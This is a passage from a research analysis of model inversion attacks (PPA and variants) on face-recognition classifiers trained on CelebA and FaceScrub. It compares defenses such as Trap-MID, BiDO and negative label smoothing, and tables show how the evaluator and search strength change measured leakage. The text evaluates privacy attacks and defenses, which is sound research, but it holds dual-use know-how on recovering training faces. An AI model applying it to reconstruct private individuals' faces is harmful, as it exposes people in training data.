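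Testing a few alternatives one at a time isn't enough to rule out a failed search. According to Smith and colleagues, the original evaluation of negative label smoothing included both a larger step size and a cross-entropy loss, but never together. Inspecting the gradients can't rule one out either. With negative label smoothing, the gradients visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth even while standard PPA failed. With Trap-MID, they showed much less of a face, yet the stronger search reached 87%.

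### Why the starting figures differ between studies

Standard PPA's accuracy against an undefended ResNet-152 trained on CelebA ranges from 46% to 94%, although all the studies used FFHQ as public data.

| Study | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 45.9% | 0.85 |
| Torp and colleagues | 49.7% | 0.84 |
| Struppek and colleagues | 80.6% | 0.74 |
| *MIBench* | 93.6% | 0.71 |

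The evaluation classifiers are probably not the main reason the studies' results differ. FaceNet distance doesn't depend on those classifiers, and it ranks the studies in the same order. Smith and colleagues' evaluator was also about as accurate on real photographs as the benchmark's (91% and 92%).

Nor can the choice of targets explain the gap. Torp and colleagues attacked a random 75 of the 1,000 people. Even if the attack always succeeded for some people and always failed for the rest, the 95% margin of error would be about

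$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{75}} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

which is far less than the 31 points between their result and the one from 2022.

The target classifiers are a more plausible cause. The two networks with the lowest scores recognized about 84% of held-out photographs, compared with 90% for the benchmark's network. Torp and colleagues set aside more data for validation and testing, which left roughly 22 training photographs per person, compared with 24 in the benchmark and 27 in the 2022 experiments. These differences may contribute, but they don't closely match the attack results, since the benchmark's network leaked the most.

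The length of the search may also matter, since the two studies with low scores used 20 fewer steps on CelebA than Struppek and colleagues did. On FaceScrub, where all three used 50 steps, their results were much closer, at 82%, 88% and 93%. But PPA reduces its step size after steps 30 and 40, so 20 more steps might not change the faces much. The same CelebA network that scored 45.9% scored 69.5% under the altered loss and step size, which is better evidence that the search was too weak. That closes about two-thirds of the gap to the 2022 figure with no change to the classifier.

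No study has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. The low figures also aren't independent, because the two studies share authors and some trained networks. A defense's score means little without an undefended baseline from the same study. For example, an attack accuracy of 47% on CelebA would seem to show strong protection if the baseline were the benchmark's 94%, but no protection if it were 46%.

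### Which results depend on the scoring

Scoring the same images with the robust evaluator changes which defenses appear to work on FaceScrub:

| Defense | Standard PPA, standard evaluator | Standard PPA, robust evaluator | Best of three, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 46.3% | 76.4% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 47.0% | 58.1% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 23.2% | 65.5% |
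| MID | 39.1% | 21.9% | 36.4% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 6.9% | 47.6% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

When measured with the robust evaluator, BiDO and RoLSS show no benefit against standard PPA, but both again appear to help against the best search. With either evaluator, standard PPA misses much of the leakage from negative label smoothing and Trap-MID, and leakage after anti-adversarial training is low. The apparent effect of ordinary adversarial training depends on the evaluator, as the previous section showed.

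The shuffled-label result doesn't depend on an evaluation classifier, but the removed-pixel result does, at least for its main figure of 59.2%. If most of the reconstructions counted in that figure don't look like the right person, as Gemini's verdicts on similar PPA attacks suggest, the network trained on 2% of the pixels revealed much less than the figure implies. The comparison with the early-stopped network is more reliable, because both networks' results would probably include many false positives, and their FaceNet distances under IF-GMI were nearly equal (0.770 and 0.772). Torp and colleagues didn't have people judge either set of images.
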